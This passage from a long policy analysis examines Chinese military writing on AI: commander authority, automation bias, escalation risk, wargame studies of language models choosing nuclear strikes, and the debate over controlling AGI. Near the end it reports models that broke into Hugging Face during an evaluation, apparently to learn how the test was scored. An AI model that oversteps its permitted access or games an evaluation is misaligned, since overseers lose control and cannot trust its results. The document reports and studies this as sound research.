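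The newspaper was also writing much more about AI in general, so the raw increase needs to be compared with that growth. The yearly rates below are averages over the seven years, calculated from Lim's figures.

| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times | 15% |
| Link AI to command | – | – | about 3 times | about 17% |
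| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times | 19% |

The assertions grew faster than AI coverage, from 4.7% to 6.1% of it. Articles linking AI to command are a better comparison, though, because there is no reason for an article about warehouse robots to mention a commander's authority. If the assertions had only kept pace with the articles on AI and command, which "roughly tripled", there would have been about 135 in 2025. There were only 18 more than that, and "roughly tripled" is too imprecise to put much weight on the difference. Lim is right that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the reassurance, but his figures give much weaker support to the idea that the newspaper has become more likely to offer it when discussing AI and command.

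Keyword counts have other limits, some of which Lim points out. He searched the full text for terms and nearby phrases such as "the commander decides", and neither people nor an automated classifier sorted the results, so the method measures how often certain wording appears. A stock sentence at the end of an enthusiastic article about autonomous swarms could count the same as Sun and Li's whole argument, and the search could miss a warning in unusual words. Comparing two years also cannot show whether the increase was steady.

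The *PLA Daily* publishes nothing without official authorisation, so Lim treats the repeated claim as an institutional commitment and does not try to infer what officers privately believe. "Commitment" may be slightly too strong a word for opinion columns. The high command has let writers make this claim for more than eight years, but on 8 December it also let Zhang Long and colleagues praise units that choose their own targets.

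### Responsibility and the commander who approves everything

The usual justification for human command in these articles is responsibility. Lim cites one from 2025 in which the author argues that AI cannot settle who holds authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. With its steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody must bear responsibility for decisions to use force in war.
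2. A machine cannot bear it.
3. A human commander can.
4. Whoever makes such a decision must also bear responsibility for it.
5. Therefore only a human commander may make it.

The second and third steps are fairly secure at present. An army can dismiss or imprison an officer, but doing the same to a program would mean nothing. The conclusion also depends on the fourth step, which is easy to overlook. Without it, a machine could choose the targets and a general could answer for the results.

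This argument has one advantage over the claim that machines lack intuition or experience. Better AI could weaken that claim, but choosing targets more accurately than any colonel would not by itself make a program answerable, as the second step requires.

The fourth step is open to challenge because armies already separate decisions from responsibility to some extent. A general may answer for a shot that a battery commander fired without consulting him. He could arguably answer for an autonomous weapon in the same way, since he chose to deploy it and set its limits. A defender of the argument can reply that the battery commander also answers for the shot, so a responsible person did make the decision, whereas no person makes it when an autonomous weapon selects its target. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must also reject the self-assigning units that Zhang Long and colleagues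 describe.

Suppose a colonel's software proposes 240 strikes during a 12-hour shift, and he approves every one after about ten seconds. He is human, he formally makes each decision, and his superiors can punish him if a strike goes wrong. This satisfies all four premises, even though the software has in practice chosen every target. The argument therefore shows that someone can be blamed for a strike, but not that anyone has used judgement in approving it.

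A stronger fourth step would fix this by requiring that the person who decides has enough time, information and freedom to refuse. That standard is demanding because even three minutes for each strike would take up the colonel's entire shift. His army would have to accept fewer strikes, employ more officers or openly let the machine decide some cases.

The threat of punishment does not necessarily make the colonel more careful. It gives him a reason to check the system's proposals, but it may also give him a reason to follow them. After a bad strike, he may find it easier to defend following the system's recommendation than overruling it.

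A commander who approves most of a system's proposals may still be using his own judgement, because most of a good system's proposals should be approved. An army could test this by planting errors among the proposals during training and counting how many he catches. Sun and Li suggest no such test and rely instead on the commander's composure, scepticism and willingness to step in.

### Weak officers, purges and false reports

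Sun and Li assume that the person at the gate has good judgement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, argues that Chinese leaders may want AI partly because they doubt this. The study draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to predict political tensions from news and social media, or to help operational commanders plan their response to major events. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The tenders do not show which products worked or entered service.

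The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants help with decisions, but much weaker evidence of why. The study's summary states that the PLA sees such software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but its conclusions say only that this may be so, and cite an earlier essay by Bresnick rather than a tender. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that many other armies are buying similar systems, and some of those armies presumably trust their officers. The same three researchers repeated the argument in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay from which Lim quotes the phrase "weak and inexperienced".

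Lim replies first that the idea of replacing commanders with AI has almost no support in the *PLA Daily*. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found much the same in their earlier survey. But this is weak evidence, because an official newspaper could hardly announce that Xi distrusts his commanders, whether or not he does.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, because supporting a weak officer is different from replacing him. An inexperienced brigade commander who relies on software still signs the order, so he formally keeps the authority that the *PLA Daily* insists on. But he is less likely than an experienced commander to notice bad advice, so if the CSET researchers are right about the motive, the PLA would be giving the software to the officers least able to question it.

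Lim's second reply is about the purges in the Chinese high command. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection, was then the only one left of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. Liu's post was still vacant when Lim wrote in August.

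Brookings' *Is China's military as strong as it looks?* argues that the purges serve political control of the army more than they fight corruption. In *The Danger in the Middle*, Wuthnow (2026) expects later commanders to have better credentials but less power to push back if Xi becomes too optimistic about war. An officer who is afraid to contradict Xi may also hesitate to overrule software that Xi has urged the army to adopt.

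According to Lim, the purges also threaten the accuracy of the data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong incentive to report good news, and decision-support software then treats their reports as facts. If five brigades have 100 vehicles each, and every brigade reports 90 fit for use when only 70 are, the planning software will count 450 vehicles when only 350 are usable. A commander who checks the software's arithmetic will find nothing wrong, because the error is in the reports.

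China's leaders know that units falsify reports. New disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in the *PLA Daily* in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The rise in mentions does not prove that falsification increased, because the newspaper may have been publicising the new rules. Lim found well over a hundred articles that discuss AI and data integrity together, but none that connects pressure within the army to misreport with the data its AI will use. He acknowledges that the writers may see the connection but be unable to print it.

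His argument applies mainly to software that depends on reports from people, such as readiness and logistics tools. A frightened officer cannot easily alter a sonar recording or a satellite image. Many of the tenders in the CSET study concern sensors, and the strategic systems it describes draw heavily on public news and commercial data. False reports could therefore seriously impair some planning software but leave much of the PLA's other AI unaffected.

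Chinese officers seldom defend human command in terms of party control, although the Communist Party has long insisted on controlling the army. In Lim's collection, references to commanders, the battlefield and the chain of command outnumber references to party control by more than 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, since a professional argument can also serve a political purpose. An officer who defends the commander's authority against algorithms is also defending his profession, and may be defending it against political interference too.

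The party still has reason to worry that an autonomous unit could escape its control by crossing a political bottom line, and that a completely obedient staff could mislead it. The June article criticises AI for telling commanders what they want to hear, and the disciplinary regulations describe army units doing something very similar.

### The Western debate on automation bias

Western military writers also worry about passive officers. Guthrie, writing on the Australian Army's professional website, fears that staff who merely supervise and approve AI output will turn the defence force into an organisation of "validators rather than thinkers". Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) argues that the American dispute over autonomous weapons has obscured the deeper danger that language models may weaken human judgement. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop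 and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, links the problem to people's habit of handing mental work to a tool.

The Chinese articles describe largely the same problem as research on automation bias, but with a different emphasis. Sun and Li add a political danger that this research rarely discusses, and they are concerned with senior commanders as well as operators. Chinese officials also direct the criticism at Washington. In March 2026, for example, a defence ministry spokesman objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, as reported in Tencent News's *Military Use of AI Must Remain Under Human Leadership* (2026).

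Much Western work on automation bias began with experiments on operators, and its remedies include changes to displays, software and training. Guthrie is closer to Sun and Li, because he wants armies to train and defend intellectual rigour as a form of force protection.

Older experimental evidence suggests that telling officers to stay alert will not be enough. Volunteers in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight experiment already had the means of cross-checking that Sun and Li recommend, but often did not use it. They were not trained commanders, though, so an experienced officer might do better.

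## Chinese military scholars on AI and escalation

Sun and Li's fear that units will cross political bottom lines reflects an older concern in the PLA. Chinese strategists expect political leaders to control how a conflict starts, how large it grows and when it ends. They call this "war situation control", which covers much of what Western writers mean by escalation control. Many Chinese defence scholars worry that AI will make this control much harder.

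### The older confidence

The PLA National Defense University's textbook for senior officers, *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), describes a military crisis as a crossroads between war and peace, with high stakes, little time and a serious risk of losing control. But it is fairly optimistic about leaders' ability to manage a crisis, holding that politics determines whether it stays controllable and that the parties can "always find a balance of interests through bargaining".

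The university lists four ways to handle a crisis. Leaders can *stop* it by limiting its aims, area and pace. They can *influence* its course, or *shelve* it by freezing the dispute or keeping it alive at a low level. They can also *guide* it, which means exploiting it, for example to carry out old military plans they had no chance to introduce before. Its examples are American troop deployments in Central Asia and the Middle East after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and China's decision in 2008 to send warships to escort shipping off Somalia. These are easy cases, because neither government faced a rival of similar strength.

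If threats fail, the university recommends moderate combat, on the theory that a small battle can prevent a large war. According to *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024), official PLA guidance from 2013 also treated measured escalation as politically useful. Alison Kaufman, an American analyst quoted in Asia Times, thinks PLA planners may become more confident of controlling escalation as their technology improves. *Planning for Escalation*, from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, identifies a weakness in this thinking: PLA writers rarely acknowledge that an opponent may misread a step meant to calm things down.

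The textbook states that a crisis neither side intended usually carries little risk of escalating, but it also warns that an unexpected incident between states with fundamental conflicts of interest is very likely to increase hostility. China and the United States plainly have such a conflict over Taiwan, so a technology that causes more accidents would be a serious problem for them.

### Bresnick's review

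Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war and found their authors much less confident. Most work for the PLA or the defence industry. They worry about the pace of operations, machines taking over decisions, systems whose behaviour nobody can explain, and automated cyberattacks. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect military AI to "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Others fear that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

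In almost every paper he read that touched on escalation, the writers expected AI to make it harder to control. He doesn't say how many papers that was, so it could be 15 or 45. The articles probably also overlap heavily with those in his CSET report of the same year, whose search terms favoured worried authors.

Bresnick warns against reading the articles as authoritative PLA guidance, because they are academic work by a subset of experts, unlike the 2020 textbook, which has official standing. He also saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises.

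He considers the scholars' apparent disagreement with the older theory most important. The disagreement is real but narrower than it sounds, because the textbook already accepts that crises can run out of control, and Chinese theorists were already less confident about controlling nuclear escalation than conventional fighting. The newer articles cast doubt on the means of control. To steer a crisis, a leader has to know what happened, send signals the other side will understand and use only as much force as intended, and AI could interfere with all three.

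### Chinese writing since 2024

Later Chinese authors make much the same argument, but the clearest examples come from civilians. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, traces the danger from single weapons to whole theatres of war and then to nuclear deterrence. Qi writes that a fast battlefield could exceed commanders' control or "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. The essay also appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection in which Xiao Qian worries that governments will mistake system failures for hostile intent.

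There is less evidence from inside the PLA. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation in the journals they read from 2024 and 2025, but the army's newspaper published an article by Sun and Li raising the concern as late as December 2026. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, emphasised AI's growing power, writing in September that it had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The concern has persisted since Bresnick's review, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has spread among officers.

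### Testing the argument

The Chinese authors' argument has five main steps, from faster operations to a nuclear crisis. The first is that faster operations allow more moves before leaders can respond. If a government needs 30 minutes to gather its leaders and agree on a response, three moves pass in that time when human crews take ten minutes to answer each one, and 60 pass when automated systems take 30 seconds. This is probably the soundest part of the argument, but it assumes that the machines are allowed to keep acting without new permission. AI can also save time, for instance by sorting intelligence reports sooner.

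China's political system makes the shortage of time worse. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who writes that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

Opaque systems can cause misreading on both sides. A commander may not understand why his own weapon fired, and his opponent may think a malfunction was a deliberate attack. But if everyone knows that unmanned boats misfire, a single shot is weaker evidence of hostile intent, which could give a cautious leader a reason to wait. An attacker could then use malfunction as an excuse, which would make an honest explanation harder to believe.

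Some of the scholars in Bresnick's review expect rivalry to make countries deploy AI before they have tested it properly. Qi similarly describes two powers that "win the race but lose security". Events in the United States lend this some support. The Pentagon ordered deep staff cuts at its testing office in 2025, and the White House then pressed for faster adoption. But a weapon that fails gives an army no advantage, so competition is also a reason to test. The risk of escalation doesn't depend on poor testing in any case, because two well-tested systems that return fire within a second could still turn a skirmish into a battle.

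In the next step, weapons with delegated authority fire first. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2022) noted that nuclear command in both countries required human decisions but shipboard defences in a naval confrontation did not. Navies have used automatic defensive guns since about 1980, and none has started a war. In 1996, one on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The crew survived, and the two allies had no reason to suspect an attack. As the Chinese textbook suggests, the danger of a mistaken shot depends largely on who is hit.

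The fighting must then reach nuclear command systems. This could happen if a country uses the same satellites, radars or communication lines for its conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack meant to blind its ships might look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Qi adds that AI may help the stronger side find the other's nuclear weapons, and the weaker side might then feel that it must use them before they are destroyed. But conventional fighting between nuclear powers does not always go that far. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts that India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025 and that the conflict lasted only days.

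### A crisis at sea

Suppose a Chinese destroyer and six unmanned boats are following an American destroyer near a disputed reef. Beijing wants to show resolve but doesn't want a war.

| Time | What happens | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Before sailing | The Chinese commander lets the boats fire in self-defence without asking, because the Americans may jam their links. | The commander, by requiring approval for each shot or keeping the boats farther away |
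| 10:00:00 | An American drone dives to photograph a boat. In the boat's training data only attackers dived like this, so its software reports an incoming missile. | An operator, if the link works and he doubts the report within seconds |
| 10:00:05 | The boat launches two missiles. One destroys the drone and the other flies on towards the American ship, whose automatic defences shoot it down. | Nobody, unless somebody set tighter limits beforehand |
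| 10:02 | The American captain sinks the boat. The record of why it fired goes down with it. | The captain, who has lost no sailors and could hold fire |
| 10:20 | Washington hears that China fired first. Beijing hears that the Americans sank a Chinese boat. | Leaders on either side, by calling the other and waiting |
| 13:00 | Beijing orders a limited missile strike to end the matter. Washington sees a second attack and disables a PLA communications network. | Both leaders, and the American planners who choose the network |
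| 13:40 | The network also serves a nuclear missile brigade, which goes silent. Some advisers tell Xi that he may soon lose his nuclear forces. | Xi, by waiting, and Washington, by explaining what it attacked |

People could stop the crisis at every stage except the third, which lasts only seconds. Most of the escalation comes from human decisions made over more than three hours, so the phrase "machine speed" exaggerates the machines' role. The machines fire the first shots, but the American captain sinks the evidence that would have explained them, and the leaders then make understandable decisions based on poor information. Beijing's limited strike follows the textbook's advice about small battles, but it fails because Washington interprets it differently, a risk NBR warns about.

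Restrictions are easiest to accept before the ships sail, when the Chinese commander gives up only some speed of response. By 13:00, either leader would have to leave an attack unanswered to accept them.

### American writing on the same risk

American authors describe much the same danger. CNAS (2021) compared the Chinese idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control, with the American term "hyperwar". It added that even AI that works properly could threaten international stability. In RAND's 2020 wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This gives the argument some experimental support, though the players did not face real losses.

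The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not address the risk of a war that grows out of intended attacks, but Qi points out that a separate US political declaration on responsible military AI does call for safeguards against unintended escalation.

Confidence about managing escalation also appears in American policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has said that the United States will focus on limited options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation" if a conventional war between great powers threatens to turn nuclear. Perry World House cites this as an example of nuclear-armed states investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. The PLA textbook goes further in one respect, because it tells officers to look for gains in a crisis. Chinese scholars who call AI-driven crises uncontrollable therefore also undermine the case for exploiting them.

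### The nuclear pledge and later talks

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The pledge covers that decision but not the warning, targeting and communications that inform it, so a person could obey it and still act on a machine's error. If a missile brigade went silent during a crisis at sea, for example, the pledge would apply only to a later decision to use nuclear weapons.

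Neither country seems likely to keep AI out of those supporting systems. Sun Chenghao, in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He proposes dividing nuclear decision-making into steps, assessing the risk at each one and looking for red lines that both sides can accept. He would also invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the pledge. American commentators in Breaking Defense (2025) had made a similar proposal and noted that Britain and France had already issued comparable statements. They also wanted the governments to work out how to implement and verify the pledge.

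The two governments returned to the subject at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the channel as covering "AI-related incidents", while the White House calls them "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term "super intelligence". If the American phrase covers only the most advanced systems, it might exclude a simple program on a patrol boat.

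The Chinese account of the summit also states that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader than the 2024 pledge. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to try to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. Like those measures, the arrangements could be useful without limiting any weapon.

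US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their public positions still differed, as the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

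The next day Bessent announced a wider understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his television interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but then spoke only of "major military actions". The difference matters because the boat's first shot at a drone would be a military decision but hardly a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since the colonel who approves 240 strikes in a shift is involved in all of them.

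Experts have proposed more precise rules. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Melanie Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule is stricter than the 2024 pledge, but it might not have prevented the cyberattack at 13:00, which people ordered without knowing what else the network carried. Her Chinese co-author, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants to ban AI that independently attacks nuclear command systems and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September, according to AsiaOne.

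Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, and Qi has suggested how such a channel might work. Officials would first use it to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and would leave blame for later. They would quickly exchange a few facts, including the time of the anomaly, the affected sector, how confident they are about who caused it and what they have done to contain it. In the crisis at sea, Beijing could have used such a call at 10:20 to tell Washington that it had not ordered the shot, but this would have helped only if Washington believed it.

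### Whether the warnings are diplomacy

Chinese warnings about AI and escalation also serve diplomatic purposes, since a country that thinks it is behind in military AI has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down. In a 2021 position paper, China asked other states to regulate military AI and listed "escalation of conflicts" among the risks. Shen Jian, the country's disarmament ambassador, repeated the concern at the UN in June 2026. China also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. In the essay that warns about misread malfunctions, Xiao Qian also criticizes American export controls and calls on Washington to change its "mindset".

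The objection works best against English-language essays written for American readers. It is weaker against the articles in Bresnick's review, where officers and defence engineers write largely for their colleagues and contradict a theory that their own army teaches. But they know that foreigners read Chinese journals, and a warning that a crisis may run out of control can also deter a rival navy from coming too close. The 2020 textbook advises officials to plan carefully how and when to release information during a crisis, and how much to release.

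The warnings may be right even if China has a diplomatic motive for making them, since American researchers who don't share its interests have reached similar conclusions. The motive matters more for predicting what Beijing would do. A government that feared accidental escalation would probably keep its lines of communication open, and the textbook tells officers that communication becomes more important as the danger grows. But China cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2023 its officials did not answer the US defence secretary's calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States.

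## Chinese military writing on general AI that people cannot supervise

Most Chinese writing on escalation describes machines that are fast and unreliable but no more intelligent than the officers who use them. Rong and Hu (2025) considered a more distant danger in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which filled a page of the *PLA Daily* in January 2025. They asked whether people could still control an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, if it later surpassed them.

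Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng belong to the joint operations college of the PLA National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their article is only opinion, but they were well placed to know how the PLA thinks about war.

### Who may fire

Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science itself, not just improve existing weapons as is commonly assumed, and to produce swarms of autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to defend against. They doubt that AGI will lead to fewer wars, which some scholars hope for because better intelligence should make miscalculation rarer. AGI is opaque and nobody has experience of using it, and its accurate predictions may tempt leaders into desperate gambles. If attackers have the advantage, each side may also decide that striking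 first is the best defence.

They then argue that an AGI loses much of its deterrent power if commanders keep the authority to fire, but that handing over this authority lets machines with no stake in human life decide who lives.

The first half of the dilemma has some experimental support. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But this matters most when a delay would leave a state unable to respond. A country with missile submarines at sea can take hours to decide and still retaliate, so an attacker gains little if that country's leaders are slow. Automation can also cause a launch by mistake. If an automatic system has a 1% chance of doing so in each crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 crises is about 18%.

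### Hinton's precedent and the call for alignment

To show that supervision might fail, Rong and Hu cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. Hinton has elsewhere allowed one exception, a baby that controls its mother. Generals, who often command staff officers cleverer than themselves, might be another. But the difference in intelligence between two officers is small, and generals rely on law, loyalty and the threat of punishment, none of which would obviously work on a program. The lack of precedents does not prove that control is impossible, because nobody has ever designed a more intelligent being from scratch, but it leaves armies with no tested method to copy.

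Rong and Hu conclude that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" to human values. In AI research, alignment means giving a system goals that match what people intend, so that it behaves well even when nobody is checking. This answers Hinton's worry better than supervision does, because it doesn't require a supervisor cleverer than the machine. But Rong and Hu propose no method for alignment and don't say whose values they mean. An AGI aligned only with its commander's intent would carry out an unlawful order. Aligning it with wider human values instead might lead it to refuse a lawful one.

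Rong and Hu argue for human control of AI partly because people may misuse it in moments of passion or impulse. The translator, who posted an annotated English version on the web forum LessWrong, finds this logic strange, since the impulsive people would be the ones in control. The argument makes more sense if Rong and Hu want institutions to restrain individuals.

Rong and Hu end by telling readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously. Their two priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. The translator notes that the Chinese word for "surprise attack" means a sudden military strike, not a technological surprise. Rong and Hu also call for stronger oversight, but not as one of the two priorities. An army that fears such an attack has a reason to be less cautious and field its own AGI before it knows how to supervise it. Chinese officers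 had some grounds for this fear. Two months earlier, a commission that advises the US Congress had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

### The wargame they cite

Rong and Hu argue against handing over firing authority by citing wargame research at "Cornell University" in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even in a neutral posture. The study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). None of them worked at Cornell, which hosts the preprint server where the paper first appeared. "Neutral" described the starting scenario, in which nobody had yet attacked anyone, but the countries' goals already clashed because some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it.

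Rivera and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries interacting for 14 days, with the same language model running all eight in each simulation. Each day the model wrote down its private reasoning for each country and chose up to three actions, plus messages, from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the next day started from that summary. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), with ten simulations of each combination. They scored every action for severity on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with posturing at 4 and violent escalation at 28.

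All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Their use of nuclear weapons differed widely in the neutral scenario.

| Model | Nuclear share of all actions | Average nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Rong and Hu's summary is too broad, because GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in any of the three scenarios. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, but the eight countries it ran took nearly 600 actions per simulation, so on average they launched more than one nuclear attack every fortnight.

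GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Its justification for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." No sensible army would use such a model, but Rivera and colleagues warn that safety training is fairly easy to remove. They suspect the models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than how they shrink, but did not test this.

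### What later experiments found

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it took no nuclear actions. Lowering the randomness setting reduced the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

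That conclusion is too strong for a test of one model. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much calmer, other words can presumably make it more aggressive, and an officer under pressure may use them. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a commander could not tell from their results whether the advice had improved or only become milder.

The problem persists in newer models. Payne had three models from 2025 play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 crisis games. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game randomly replaced some moves with more extreme ones to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Every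 game began as a nuclear crisis, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the models would behave in calmer situations.

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. An army that tested it only in exercises without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne cannot attribute the whole increase to time pressure.

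In the largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries and wordings, and asked each question five times. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of those recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its model behaves.

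Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. A staff officer who asks once and gives a general the answer as the machine's assessment may be passing on something close to chance. The researchers also found that seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea.

The models in these experiments escalated, which supports Rong and Hu's reluctance to let a machine fire. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people could supervise a superior intelligence, because nobody in them tried to supervise the models and no model ignored an order to stop.

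### One term, two meanings

Outsiders disagree about how much China's leaders care about artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous. It can mean AGI, in the sense of a machine that equals people, or merely "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot that handles many tasks. A policy commitment to develop it may therefore mean a race for human-level AI or a plan to spread useful software through the economy.

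Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, argued in October 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. Rong and Hu's translator criticises his analysis because much of its evidence uses the ambiguous term and fits the plainer meaning better. Other researchers have found little sign of a top-down AGI effort, though one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, acknowledged he could not see into China's defence sector.

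Rong and Hu write the Chinese term for AGI once and then use the English letters "AGI", which the translator takes to mean the transformative kind. The editor's introduction supports that reading by defining AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans, and the passage on Hinton would make little sense otherwise. But Rong and Hu also call large language models a representative form of AGI. Their argument is therefore sometimes about a machine nobody had built and sometimes about software that Chinese offices were already using. Their evidence about nuclear escalation concerns only language models.

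### A missing sequel

According to the translator, Rong and Hu's article had no visible follow-up. PLA writers turned to more practical matters in 2025 and 2026, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this, as their RAND survey of the months around the article found little about AI that acts beyond human control. The lack of a known follow-up is weak evidence that the PLA is indifferent, since much of what it publishes is never translated.

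Parts of the argument have survived in narrower forms. *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026), reports that PLA articles about AI in combat mention human supervision, limits of responsibility and alignment between human intent and machine behaviour. Some warn of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and weaken the commander's authority. The concern in these articles is getting a machine to do what its users want, which is a smaller problem than supervising a machine that is smarter than they are.

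Civilians have continued to debate the subject more fully. In February 2026 People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Zeng doubts that training on human feedback, the usual way to instil values in a model, would work on such a system. He would rather slow development a little than risk catastrophe, and he wants an effective international body to coordinate safety. Rong and Hu also want caution but never suggest slowing development.

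PLA writers had an obvious occasion to return to the subject that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident is better evidence than any wargame for the danger Rong and Hu describe, because the agents acted in the real world and crossed boundaries that people had set.

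China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, wrote about the incident in a popular style. It told readers that an American model "went rogue and escaped" (translation by the newsletter Sinocism) and that their own phones and computers might be next. It also wrote that mainstream American models could not handle the malicious code. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes a Chinese open-source model as part of the defence, so the story made China look good as well as frightening its public. No PLA comment on the incident is known.

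### What Chinese officials have said

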